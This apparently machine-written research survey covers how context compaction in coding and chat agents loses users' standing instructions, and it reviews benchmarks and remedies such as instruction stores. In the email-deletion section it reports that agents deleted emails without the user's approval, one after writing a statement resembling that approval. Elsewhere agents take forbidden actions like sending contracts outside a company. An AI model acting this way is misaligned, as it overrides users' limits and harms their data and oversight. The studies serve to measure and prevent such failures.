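*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code compact the history repeatedly. Each new summary covers the previous summary and whatever has happened since, so a rule lasts only if every summary keeps it.

Agents usually keep the full transcript in storage, but summarizing it again for each question would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that using Claude Fable 5 to summarize 800,000 tokens of history in 100,000 tokens would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. Agents therefore write the summary before the next question arrives.

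As with pruning, that should suit a rule that applies to every question. Such a rule is also short. The JSON rule has fewer than ten tokens, while a typical summary has several hundred, so lack of space is unlikely to be the main reason for leaving it out.

A more likely reason is the purpose of the summary. Under the default prompt in *CompAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for compaction in agents, the model must preserve "key facts, decisions, tool call results, and context needed for continuing the conversation". The prompt doesn't mention the user's rules. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task, whereas constraints are needed "only to continue correctly". A summary of a conversation about football can cover the teams, the scores and the user's last question, and seem complete without mentioning an instruction to reply in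 JSON.

### How ConPact tests summaries

The most detailed test comes from Wang and colleagues, who first posted it in August 2026. Their benchmark, ConPact, contains 15 standing instructions, three from each of their five types.

| Type | One of the three rules |
|---|---|
| Action | Draft emails, but leave the user to send them |
| Information | Never include the user's name in a reply or a tool call |
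| Process | Restate the question in one sentence before answering |
| Preference | Give measurements in metric units |
| Output | Reply only in bullet points |

The researchers inserted these rules into existing records of three kinds of work. Most records were too short, so the researchers joined several together to make histories of about 100,000 tokens each, roughly 80 percent of a 128,000-token context window. The table gives averages per history.

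| Scenario | Source | Turns | User's turns | Records joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | WildChat | 519 | 257 | 128 |
| Agent using tools | Hermes Agent | 120 | 9 | 7 |
| Research on the web | OpenResearcher | 310 | 1 | 1 |

The researchers tested each method 750 times per scenario, using 15 rules in each of 50 histories. In the default test, the rule appeared once, in the user's first message, and began with "For the rest of this session". Other tests placed the rule in the middle or at the end of the history, or repeated it. The researchers also compared four framings of the rule: with only the session phrase, with only the words "This is an important constraint", with both, and with neither.

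GPT-5.4 judged whether each summary kept the instruction. A person checked 50 of the summaries without seeing its verdicts and agreed with every verdict. In the compliance test, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, chose between two replies. For example, if the rule called for metric units and the user asked how tall Mount Everest is, the options were 8,849 metres and 29,032 feet.

### How many rules survived

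The table shows the percentage of rules retained in the default test. "Anthropic" is that company's standard compaction prompt, which has no section for constraints. "Pi-mono" is the OpenClaw agent's seven-section prompt, which has one section for constraints and preferences.

| Method | Agent | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
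| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, pi-mono | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, pi-mono | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

Wang and colleagues report an average retention of 17 percent, the plain average of these 24 figures. That average depends heavily on the choice of methods. The 18 figures for summaries average 23 percent, with 9 percent for the three open-weight models and 50 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini also had a harder task in one respect, because its histories were 220,000 tokens long to suit its larger window. Because of the cost, the researchers ran only about 300 tests per scenario on GPT-5.4-mini and did not test flagship models with million-token windows.

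The two methods that write no summary unsurprisingly scored zero. Keeping only the latest five turns will almost always lose a rule from the first message. The researchers limited LLMLingua-2 to 500 tokens, about half a percent of the history, to match the length of the summaries. At its default setting, it would have kept more than 10,000 tokens.

A constraints section helped a lot in some cases. With the pi-mono prompt, which has one, GPT-5.4-mini kept almost every rule from the research histories. But with the same prompt it kept only 6.7 percent of the rules from the chats, fewer than with Anthropic's prompt, so a constraints section doesn't guarantee that the summary will include the rule.

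### From retention to compliance

ConPact combines its compliance rates in one measure:

effective retention = (c_compacted − c_without) / (c_upper − c_without)

Here c_compacted is the compliance rate after compaction, c_without is the rate with a full history that never contained the rule, and c_upper is the rate when the rule comes directly after the summary. A result of 1 means compaction preserved the rule's whole effect on the replies, and 0 means it preserved none.

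With Anthropic's prompt on the agent histories, for example, gpt-oss-120b complied 46.1 percent of the time without the rule, 58.5 percent after compaction and 98.3 percent with the rule after the summary. Effective retention is (58.5 − 46.1) / (98.3 − 46.1), or about 24 percent. The rule appeared in 18.5 percent of the summaries.

Effective retention is probably a little too high as a measure. LLMLingua-2 retained none of the rules in these histories, yet its effective retention was 7.5 percent. Apparently, shortening a history can change which option the model picks even when the rule is gone. If we instead use LLMLingua-2's compliance rate of 50.1 percent as the baseline, effective retention for gpt-oss-120b falls to about 17 percent, close to its actual retention.

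Compliance was also low when the model wasn't limited to two options. For six of the rules, Wang and colleagues let the model write any reply or call any tool. It complied in 31.8 percent of cases after compaction, compared with 27.8 percent without the rule and 99.7 percent when the rule was placed after the summary. These figures exclude replies that the judge couldn't classify. In one case, the user had asked for email drafts only, but the model sent the email after compaction.

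### Rules about format

The output rules are the closest to "Answer in JSON". They require bullet points only, numbers written as words, and a fixed sentence at the end of every reply. No method tested at 100,000 tokens retained more than 36 percent of any type of rule, including output rules, on average over the three scenarios.

The best of those methods, gpt-oss-120b with the pi-mono prompt, retained 36 percent of preference rules but only about 19 percent of all rules, which implies an average of about 14 percent for the other four types. In the chat histories, it retained no output rules, and no method tested at that length retained more than 10 percent of any type.

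Process rules did worst on average, and two of the three are partly about format. One asks the model to begin by restating the question, and the other asks for a one-line summary at the end of each task.

The preference rules may have done best because they name a subject. They apply when the assistant recommends papers, gives measurements or cites something. Their advantage came largely from the research histories, where papers and citations are part of the work. Wang and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits the idea that summaries are more likely to keep material related to the task.

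### The effects of length, placement and wording

Retention was much better in short histories, reaching about 90 percent at 10,000 tokens in the agent scenario. The summaries hardly grow with the history. With the pi-mono prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote 533 tokens on average for a 10,000-token agent history and 631 for a 100,000-token one. The longer history is therefore about 160 times the length of its summary, compared with 19 times for the shorter one, so its summary has to condense or omit far more.

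A rule near the end also survived more often. The table shows retention for the same model, prompt and scenario.

| Position of the rule | 50,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First user message | 59% | 36% |
| Middle | 70% | 57% |
| Last user message | 81% | 80% |

Wang and colleagues attribute this to a rule's distance from the request for a summary, which comes at the end of the history. Halving the history brings an early rule much closer to that request but hardly moves a late one, which matches the pattern. The pattern would also fit if the model treated older rules as less likely to be current, because halving the history also makes an early rule more recent.

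Wording made a smaller difference. In the same scenario at 100,000 tokens, retention was 24 percent for the plain rule, 36 percent with "For the rest of this session", 38 percent with "This is an important constraint" and 37 percent with both. Repeating the rule also helped. In the chats, retention with gpt-oss-120b and Anthropic's prompt rose quickly as the number of repetitions went from one to ten, then levelled off at around 30, a number few users would reach.

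### Did the model think the rule had expired?

Each chat history joins about 128 separate conversations, and the rule is in the first message of the first one. This is a weakness because, although the researchers joined conversations on similar subjects, a model that detects the breaks between them could reasonably treat the rule as part of a conversation that ended long ago.

The phrase "For the rest of this session" only partly resolves this. The default test already included it, and the open-weight models still retained only 0 to 3.3 percent of the rules in the chats. But a model that treats the 128 conversations as separate sessions can take the phrase as confirmation that the rule has expired. The comparison of wordings doesn't settle the question for the chats, because it used the agent histories, which join only about seven records.

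In all three scenarios, the researchers added the rule to a user's message but left the assistant's old replies unchanged. After "Reply in bullet points only", the history may contain hundreds of replies in ordinary paragraphs, with no complaint from the user. However the rule is worded, a careful reader might decide that the user had dropped it or never cared much about it.

Other results make it unlikely that these flaws explain the whole loss. Each research history is a single unbroken task, yet the open-weight models retained only 1 to 20 percent of the rules in those histories. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 cases in which people had written their own constraints into requests for software changes. The agents had seen those constraints from the start, so the histories contain neither joins nor inserted rules. The summaries retained between 21.4 and 28.6 percent of the constraints.

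In those natural cases, compliance fell less than retention did. After compaction, the model still chose the compliant option 83 to 86 percent of the time, compared with 93 or 94 percent when the researchers put the constraint back. Even with LLMLingua-2, which retained under 1 percent of the constraints, compliance was 80 percent. Many of the constraints must have matched what the model would do anyway, or been clear from the agent's earlier work. A model is less likely to follow a rule such as "Answer in JSON" by default.

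The researchers also changed the prompt for the chats to tell the model to preserve every constraint "that should continue to govern future responses". Retention rose from 1.3 to 24.8 percent for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3 to 37.6 percent for Qwen3-30B, so the models could find many of the rules they had been leaving out. In the remaining cases they may have missed the rule or judged that it no longer applied, and the test can't distinguish these. The chat figures are best treated as a pessimistic estimate for a real conversation of the same length.

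### Deleting emails without permission

ConPact also includes an experiment based on a real incident. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 an OpenClaw agent began deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, a safety research director at Meta, who had told it to confirm before acting. In a post quoted on Simon Willison's blog, Yue later wrote that compaction had "lost my original instruction".

Wang and colleagues built an inbox of 460 emails, most of them from the published archive of the energy company Enron. The user asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". A script played the user and told the agent to keep going whenever it stopped. The software compacted the history once, when it passed 100,000 tokens. The researchers ran 20 sessions to that point and continued each one five times, wording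 "keep going" differently each time.

The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted at least one email in 30 of the 100 continued sessions, and the user had approved none of the deletions. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number fell to 13.

The fall from 30 to 13 is the clearest evidence that the summaries had weakened or lost the instruction, because both sets of sessions started from the same summaries. The rise from 0 to 30 is harder to interpret, because after compaction the agent was also further into the job, when deleting is a natural next step, and it may have taken "keep going" as permission. The hundred sessions share only 20 summaries, so they amount to fewer than a hundred independent trials.

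In the 13 remaining cases, the instruction was visible to the agent, but the agent did not follow it. In one, the agent wrote a statement resembling the user's approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails.

### Do summaries favour subject matter over rules?

ConPact alone doesn't show whether summaries drop rules more often than other sentences, because it measures only how often rules survive. Its summaries were on average 182 times shorter than the histories, so they must have dropped most other sentences too.

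Salle and colleagues examined 44 real sessions with the coding agent Claude Code in which the software had compacted the history at least once. A language model listed 269 constraints that users had stated and that still applied, then judged whether the next summary conveyed each one.

The summaries lost 6 percent of the feature requirements, which specify what to build. They lost 36 percent of the instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 37 percent of the limits on what the agent could change. This is the best evidence that summaries favour the subject of the task, but the difference could also come from how agents report progress. An agent that has built half a feature will describe that feature when it reports its progress, but it may not mention an instruction about how to work.

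Overall, the summaries kept 81 percent of the constraints, far more than ConPact's 17 percent. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 81 percent includes many details of the product, which aren't standing instructions under ConPact's definition. But even the instructions about how to work survived 64 percent of the time, so in real coding sessions a single compaction is more likely to keep such a rule than to lose it. With a second model as the judge, the overall share kept was somewhat lower, at 75.5 percent.

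### What happens after several rounds

Salle and colleagues also tracked rules through many compactions. In their test, agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch under three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. The average number of rules missing was 0.92 in the first summary of a run, 1.93 in the tenth and 2.65 in the thirtieth.

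Part of that rise probably comes from the mix of models. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. GPT-5.3-Codex also compacted far more often at the lowest threshold, so the later averages come mostly from models that were already losing more rules. Encouragingly, Claude Opus 4.6 never dropped all three rules in the same summary.

Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, measured a steeper loss. They used 20 sets of instructions that developers had written for coding agents and published on GitHub. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running Claude Code's compaction command, was told to halve the text in each round while keeping every safety rule word for word. It still had 53 percent of the safety rules after one round and 10 percent after five.

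Halving the text five times leaves about 3 percent of it, so some of this decline was unavoidable. The first round lost 47 percent of the rules, and later rounds lost a smaller share of those remaining, on average. If every round had lost 47 percent, only 4 percent of the rules would have survived.

A capable model's summaries retained 53 percent of the safety rules, no better than cutting the text in two. In a larger sample of 50 sets, keeping only the first half of the text retained 50 percent of the rules, and keeping only the last half retained 58 percent. The scoring may be partly responsible, because Zerhoudi and colleagues cut off any output that exceeded the length limit, so a model that copied every rule but ran over would lose the ones at the end. Since the texts were instruction files with no conversation in them, the results apply only loosely to a rule that a user mentions in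 a chat.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether agents still follow a rule after their chat history is compacted. In each test, the history contains a rule followed by unrelated work, and the agent is then asked to do something the rule forbids, such as emailing a contract to a lawyer outside the company. A program, rather than a judge, checks the agent's action. Across nine tasks and seven models, agents with the full history never broke the rule. After one compaction, they took the forbidden action in 30 percent of runs, compared with 47 percent when no rule had been stated.

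After compaction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 each broke the rules in 59 percent of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19 percent and GLM-5.1 in none. With only 27 runs per model, small differences mean little. Compaction most affected rules that merely reflected a company's choices. Agents usually refused to do things like reveal a customer's social security number, whether or not the rule survived compaction. The most affected rule, which required emails to be in English, was also the closest to a format rule, and agents broke it in about two thirds of the 21 runs.

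GLM-5.1's good result came from its summaries. On the five company-policy tasks, it broke the rules in 7 percent of runs when it used its own summaries and in 53 percent when it used DeepSeek's. In a separate test, Chen gave GLM-5.1 a summary without the rule, and it broke the rule 60 percent of the time, but it never broke the rule when Chen added it to the same summary.

The experiment deliberately used short summaries. When Chen allowed 300 words, 88 percent of the rules survived and agents broke 7 percent of them. At 15 words, only 23 percent survived and violations rose to 28 percent. The histories were also short, at roughly 6,000 tokens in the one test with a reported length. The 88 percent is therefore consistent with ConPact's result of about 90 percent for 10,000-token histories. Violations reached 78 percent after four rounds of compaction.

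## Does keeping the whole conversation solve the problem?

Keeping the whole conversation solves only part of the problem. The standing instruction is always in the model's input, but the model can still break it. So a reply that breaks the instruction doesn't prove that the software dropped it.

Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, tested this with research plans. Seven models each received a brief with five to eight firm constraints, then several requests to improve the plan, such as "Make it more novel". When asked in separate copies of the conversation, the models restated the constraints with 97.3 percent accuracy. Yet the share of final plans that didn't fully meet the constraints ranged from 7.9 percent for GPT-5.4 to 93.4 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge.

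In 91 percent of these failures, the judge found that the plan stretched a constraint but didn't clearly break it. Human raters checked a sample of 109 plans and found violations in 8 percent of those written in one turn and 37 percent of those written after repeated requests for improvement. Requests like "Add one more component" also make it harder to stay within the limits in a brief, whereas an ordinary question about football doesn't make a JSON rule harder to follow. Still, these models broke constraints that they could restate almost perfectly.

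### Telling a dropped rule from an ignored one

A researcher can separate the two causes by asking the same model the same question after three versions of the conversation: the full history, the shortened history, and the shortened history with the rule restored.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Full history against perfect compliance | Failures that occur with the rule in view |
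| Full history against shortened history | The net effect of shortening, good and bad |
| Restored rule against shortened history | The harm from the missing rule |
| Restored rule against full history | The effect of removing everything except the rule |

If shortening the history removes the rule but also removes text that was distracting the model, the two effects can cancel out. Shortening can then look harmless if you measure only the net effect.

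Testing with the rule restored can overstate the harm caused by losing it, because researchers usually put the restored rule just before the question, where it also works as a reminder. A fourth version, with the full history and the rule repeated at the end, would show how much of the gain comes from the reminder.

The Rhea study comes close to this design. The model scored 7.37 with every exchange, 1.95 after retrieval and 8.18 with the rule restored. Shortening the history therefore lowered the score by a net 5.42 points, and the missing rule accounted for a loss of up to 6.23. With the rule in place, the model was still 1.82 points short of the maximum.

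### How often do models break a rule they can see?

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) ran 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. They took rules such as "Don't use any pronouns" from real chats and kept only those that suit many kinds of question and that models rarely follow by default. These rules are therefore good stand-ins for the JSON rule.

The paper's main result is that accuracy on a single rule fell by more than 11 percent between the first and last turns. The fall averaged 26 percent across 11 models. The table shows how it varied with the number of rules.

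| Rules in the conversation | Average fall | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model |
|---|---|---|
| One, from the start | 26% | At most 12% |
| Three, from the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at first, rising to three | 63% | 40% |
| Added and replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

The 63 percent figure overstates the effect of time, because it compares replies under one rule with replies under three.

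Some of these models may not have received the full history. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the software dropped the oldest turns, which could include a rule from the first message. But in the test with random changes, every active rule was at most 15 turns old, so dropped turns can't explain that fall. The growing number of active rules might explain part of it.

When the user replaced a rule with a new one, accuracy returned to roughly its first-turn level, even at turn 41, so a long conversation doesn't stop a model from following a new instruction. But compliance with the new rule then often fell faster than it had at the start, so the accumulated history seems to do some harm.

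Weak models can get worse at following instructions within a few turns. In *StateWise* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B followed 89 percent of the active rules in its first reply and 65 percent in its eighth. BEAM's low full-history scores also suggest that models can fail to follow instructions that haven't been removed, though some of its models received only part of the conversation.

### Are prohibitions harder to follow than requirements?

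In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) ran 4,416 trials on 12 models. Each model read a file of eight format rules, investigated a simulated software fault, and then wrote a report between turns 5 and 25. Compliance with prohibitions reportedly fell from 73 percent at turn 5 to 33 percent at turn 16, while compliance with requirements stayed at 100 percent.

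Those figures cover one prohibition, against bullet points, and one model, Mistral Large 3. Gamage gives results for individual rules for only four models. The table shows the percentage of reports that followed each rule at turn 5 and turn 25 for the two models with the steepest declines.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73 → 20 | 60 → 10 |
| No code blocks | 100 → 53 | 100 → 93 |
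| No headers | 100 → 87 | 100 → 100 |
| No first person | 100 → 97 | 100 → 93 |
| Never use "however" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Include the incident number | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| End with a fixed marker | 100 → 100 | 47 → 33 |

Most of the prohibitions held up well, and Qwen often broke a requirement. Of the other two models, Nemotron showed no steady trend on bullet points, and Gemma 4 followed every rule in all these trials. The results show that a visible rule can lose much of its effect within 25 turns, but they don't support a general law about prohibitions.

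Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, found nearly the opposite pattern. The study used single prompts that combined a format rule with extra work, such as a trivia question, a maths problem or an article to summarise. According to the abstract, the extra work lowered compliance by 2 to 21 percent. Rules against commas or particular words were among the least affected, while compliance fell most for rules that require something at the end of a reply.

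Models in both studies almost always avoided a banned word. Bullet points may be harder to avoid because models use them readily in technical reports. Compliance could depend more on how strongly a rule conflicts with a model's habits than on whether the rule begins with "do" or "don't", but neither study tested this.

When Mittal added one maths problem to the prompt, compliance with the JSON rule fell by 50 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B and 17 for DeepSeek-V3.1, but rose by 6 for o4-mini. Each figure comes from only six prompts, repeated in three runs. The extra task began with "Additionally, please also complete the following", so a model could reasonably have applied the format rule only to the first task.

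Mittal also tried a version with a reminder, in which compliance was between 90 and 100 percent. That version put the rule under a prominent heading and removed the original writing task, so the model had less to do. With one maths problem, the replies were about half as long. In a separate test that changed only the reminder, it raised average compliance by between 1.7 and 5.8 points, but lowered compliance in some cases. Most of those prompts contained several rules, so a reminder may work better for one rule than for five.

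### Earlier replies act as examples

A language model continues patterns in its input. If the last ten replies are in JSON, they act as examples of how to reply, whether or not the rule is still in the context. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) describes this imitation in agents and finds that it gets stronger as the context grows.

This complicates any test of a format rule, because the rule and the old replies can each produce the required format:

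| | Earlier JSON replies kept | Earlier JSON replies removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule kept** | The rule and the examples favour JSON | Only the rule favours JSON |
| **Rule removed** | Only the examples favour JSON | Nothing favours JSON |

Suppose the software keeps only the latest five exchanges. After the rule drops out, the assistant may keep writing JSON for a long time because each new JSON reply becomes another example. It would pass a compliance test during that time. But if one unusual request leads to an answer in prose, that answer becomes an example too, and no rule remains to correct the pattern. A system that retrieves turns by similarity can drop the rule and the examples together, so the format may disappear at once.

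Old replies can also undermine a rule that is still present, which is why Mistral-7B did better in MT-Eval when correct replies replaced its own. Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *Hy-MultiTurn* that good replies in the history helped models respect an early constraint. Those replies had restated the constraint, and the benefit disappeared when the researchers removed them. Keeping only the user's messages would preserve the instruction but lose such restatements.

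Examples can even compete with a newer or more authoritative instruction. In StateWise, Llama 3.1 8B still followed revoked rules in 11 percent of the later turns, possibly because it imitated its earlier replies. In *IHDec*, Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested conversations in which the user's format instructions conflicted with the system prompt, which should take priority. They link the model's failures to a history that reinforces the user's format.

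Imitation might also explain why some of Gamage's requirements lasted. Every reply that begins with "STATUS:" is an example for the model to copy, while a reply without bullet points is a much less obvious one. Gamage prefers the explanation that the rule receives less attention as text accumulates, but acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the two. Testing the model with a perfect set of earlier replies would help separate them.

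### When a shorter history gives better answers

If old replies can mislead a model, removing them should sometimes help. Li, Li and colleagues tested this in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), using conversations in which a user reveals a task piece by piece. They kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

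To test whether that gain came just from having less text to read, the researchers also tried longer replacements in a smaller sample, repeating "Acknowledged" until each was as long as the original reply. The gain was 0.068 with the long replacements and 0.069 with the short ones, so the harm came from what the old replies contained.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) examined real chats and found that replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave answers as good as those with the full history, and sometimes better ones, using about an eighth as much context. Keeping only the latest exchange often worked too. One reason is that 36 percent of the users' later messages made sense without any of the earlier conversation.

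They also looked for "context pollution", in which the model carries over an error or outdated assumption from an old reply. A language model found it in 14 percent of turns. When they replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length, the pollution disappeared from every case they retested. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an assistant can hardly carry over a mistake from a reply that is no longer there. Li and colleagues' test is more informative because it measures whether the final answer improved.

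Neither study gives a good reason to discard standing instructions. The summary method and the "Acknowledged" test both keep the user's messages, which contain those instructions. Keeping only the latest exchange would usually lose a rule from the first message. But Huang and colleagues judged overall quality and whether replies stayed on topic, and such scores can fail to reflect that loss.

### How much of the failure does each cause explain?

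The balance depends on how often the shortened history keeps the rule. Let r be the retention rate, c₁ the compliance rate when the rule is present, and c₀ the rate when it is absent. Then

compliance = r × c₁ + (1 − r) × c₀

This simple model fits the ConPact result for gpt-oss-120b on the agent histories fairly well. With r at 18.5 percent, c₁ at 98.3 percent and c₀ at 46.1 percent, it predicts 56 percent compliance after compaction, and the measured figure was 58.5 percent.

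The most direct estimate of the harm from a missing rule is the share of failures that disappear when researchers restore it:

| Test | Failures without restoring the rule | Failures with the rule restored | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhea, format rules | 80% | 18% | 77% |
| ConPact, replies in the model's own words | 68% | 0.3% | Over 99% |
| ConPact, constraints from real coding requests | 14–17% | 6–7% | Half to two thirds |
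| Chen, GLM-5.1 with a summary that omits the rule | 60% | 0% | 100% |

In ConPact's email experiment, restating the instruction cut the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13. In all these tests, a missing or weakened instruction explains at least half of the failures, and sometimes nearly all of them, though the true shares may be somewhat lower where the restored rule also worked as a reminder.

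These tests mostly used methods that often lose rules, so restoring lost rules would prevent a smaller share of failures in a system that usually keeps its rules. Suppose a model follows a format rule 75 percent of the time when the rule is present and 10 percent of the time when it is absent. If the system keeps the rule only 20 percent of the time, 77 percent of replies break it, and restoring it would prevent about two thirds of those failures. If the system keeps the rule 95 percent of the time, 28 percent of replies break it, and restoring it would prevent only about an eighth of those failures.

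For a strong model with one clear rule in a short conversation, c₁ is close to 100 percent, so a failure most likely means the rule was missing from the context. After 50 turns with several rules, many models would still break some of them even with the full history in context.

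## What keeps standing instructions from being dropped, and at what cost?

The main remedy is an instruction store, which keeps standing instructions apart from the text that the software shortens. For each new message from the user, the software does four things:

1. It runs a detector, usually a small language model, to check whether the message contains a rule for later replies.
2. If the detector finds a rule, the software adds it to the store.
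3. It shortens the rest of the conversation by its usual method.
4. It sends the main model the store, the shortened history and the new message.

If S is the store and D(x) is any rule that the detector finds in message x, the procedure is

S ← S ∪ D(x)

reply = M(S + C(H) + x)

Suppose the user writes "Answer in JSON from now on". The detector flags the message and the rule goes into S. When the user later asks "Which team scored most on Saturday?", the cosine between the rule and the question is only 0.20 in the worked example, so retrieval still leaves the rule out of C(H). The model receives the rule anyway, because the software adds S without calculating a similarity score.

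The system has to detect the rule only once, whereas retrieval has to find it again for every question. A detector that catches 90 percent of rules therefore gives a 90 percent chance that the rule reaches the model for 20 replies in a row, compared with the 12 percent calculated earlier for retrieval. But if the detector misses a rule, that rule stays out of the store unless the user repeats it.

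### How well a detector works in long histories

For the ConPact tests, Wang and colleagues built a detector by prompting Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, with no extra training. The detector looks for rules only in the user's messages. With each message, it receives the assistant's previous reply, so it can interpret a request like "do that going forward", and the current store, so it doesn't add the same rule twice.

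The detector's prompt limits it to instructions that would clearly still apply if the user asked an unrelated question several turns later. The prompt excludes one-off corrections, formatting requests for the current task and background facts. The detector restates each instruction it finds in one sentence and quotes the user's words as evidence.

When the software shortens the history, it adds the store after the shortened text. The percentages in the table are averages over six ways of shortening the history.

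| Scenario | Retention: shortened history | Retention: store | Compliance: shortened history alone | Compliance: with store | Compliance: rule always added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 11.6 | 93.7 | 54.4 | 96.2 | 98.4 |
| Research | 5.4 | 95.1 | 53.7 | 96.3 | 96.0 |
| Chat | 1.1 | 90.3 | 53.9 | 93.4 | 94.4 |

The chat result is the most impressive, because prompting the summarising model to preserve constraints had raised retention there to only 37.6 percent at best. The detector has an easier job than a summariser because it checks one message at a time for one kind of content, while a summariser has to find the rule among 100,000 tokens and also describe the task.

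The detector retained an average of 96 percent of rules about the form of the text. It did worst on rules about actions, such as not sending emails for the user, which can do the most harm when lost. It retained 88 percent of those.

Processing takes little time. A research history, which has one user message, took 0.03 seconds. Chat histories, which averaged 257 messages, took at most 12.93 seconds each, or about 0.05 seconds per message.

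These results have two gaps. The inserted rules began with "For the rest of this session", which is a strong clue for a detector, but people often leave such phrases out. Wang and colleagues also don't report how many ordinary messages the detector stored by mistake. Their compliance questions test only the inserted rule, so these messages would lower the score only if they interfered with that rule.

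### Missed rules and false alarms

Hong and colleagues do report false alarms for the recogniser that fills Rhea's instructional memory. The recogniser first looks for phrases such as "all future responses must". If it finds none, it asks Qwen3-0.6B, a model about a fifteenth the size of ConPact's, whether the message is a standing instruction, and the model answers yes or no. The prompt's examples count "Every answer should end with a joke" as a standing instruction, but not "Can you translate this into French?"

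The reported recall is 0.89, so the recogniser found 89 percent of the instructions. The precision is 0.62, so 38 percent of the messages it flagged were false alarms. The paper also gives an accuracy of 0.94 and describes a test set of 100 instructions and 100 ordinary questions.

These figures can't all come from that test set. With 100 of each, a recall of 0.89 means about 89 correct detections, and a precision of 0.62 then implies about 55 false alarms. The accuracy would be about 0.67. The figures do fit a set of 418 messages with 38 instructions, if the recogniser found 34, missed 4 and raised 21 false alarms:

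- Recall: 34 / 38 = 0.8947
- Precision: 34 / 55 = 0.6182
- Accuracy: (34 + 359) / 418 = 0.9402

If the recogniser performed as it did on the balanced set, it would mistakenly store about 55 percent of ordinary messages, and the store would soon contain half the conversation. If it performed as it did on the set of 418, it would mistakenly store 5.5 percent (21 of 380).

Hong and colleagues argue that missed instructions do far more harm than false alarms. In a simulation on their format-rule task, compliance was about 2.0 out of 10 when the recogniser missed every rule. This is close to the 1.95 they measured with retrieval and no instructional memory, as expected, because missing every rule leaves the memory empty. Compliance was about 7.7 when the recogniser caught every rule but also stored one ordinary message, compared with 8.18 for the complete system.

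Preferring false alarms to misses is sensible for a rule like the JSON one. But the simulation compares missing everything with a single false alarm, so it doesn't show the effect of multiple false alarms.

The test messages were also easy to tell apart, since the instructions were explicit and the others were plain questions. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* gives a harder pair. "Keep all future answers under 200 words" is a standing instruction, while "Summarize this article in 200 words" applies only to the current task. If a detector stored the second as a standing instruction, every later reply could end up too short.

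### Protecting a rule without a detector

Users can repeat the rule themselves, which helped in the ConPact study both before and after compaction. Repeating it afterwards is more reliable because the summary can no longer drop it, but the user has to know that compaction has happened.

Software can do the same automatically. Chen tested "constraint pinning", which sets a rule aside before compaction and puts it back afterwards. Across seven models, agents took forbidden actions in 30 percent of runs with compaction alone and in none of the 189 runs with pinning. The pinned text was about 47 tokens long, so sending it with 100 requests would add only about 4,700 tokens.

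The position of the store also affects the cost. Rhea puts its instructional memory at the start of the input, so every new entry prevents the provider from reusing the cached input that follows. If the store comes just before the question, the cache stays valid, and the rule also works as a reminder.

Another option is to put the rule somewhere that compaction doesn't touch. Chen placed the same company policies in four parts of the input and measured how much compaction increased violations in three models:

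| Where the rule was | Increase in violations (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| System message | 0 |
| User's message | 50 |
| Memory entry | 45 |
| Tool output | 33 |

The software preserved the system message during compaction, so a developer could put the instruction store there.

Instruction files give users of coding agents similar protection. These are text files, with names such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that an agent loads when it starts work on a project. If the software rereads the file after each compaction, as Claude Code does with a project's main CLAUDE.md file, a poor summary can't remove the rules in it. A rule that the user only types into the chat isn't protected. The software must also reload the original file rather than a summary of it, because the summary could omit rules.

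### Different treatment for different kinds of content

An instruction store separates rules from everything else. Zerhoudi and colleagues go further with Knowledge Triage, which sorts each item in an agent's memory into one of five types and compresses each type differently.

| Type | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | "Never prescribe contraindicated drugs" | Keep in full |
| Procedure | "Run pytest -x -tb=short before merging" | Keep in full |
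| Belief | "Backend exposes a REST API over HTTPS" | Compress |
| Preference | "Use 2-space indentation" | Compress |
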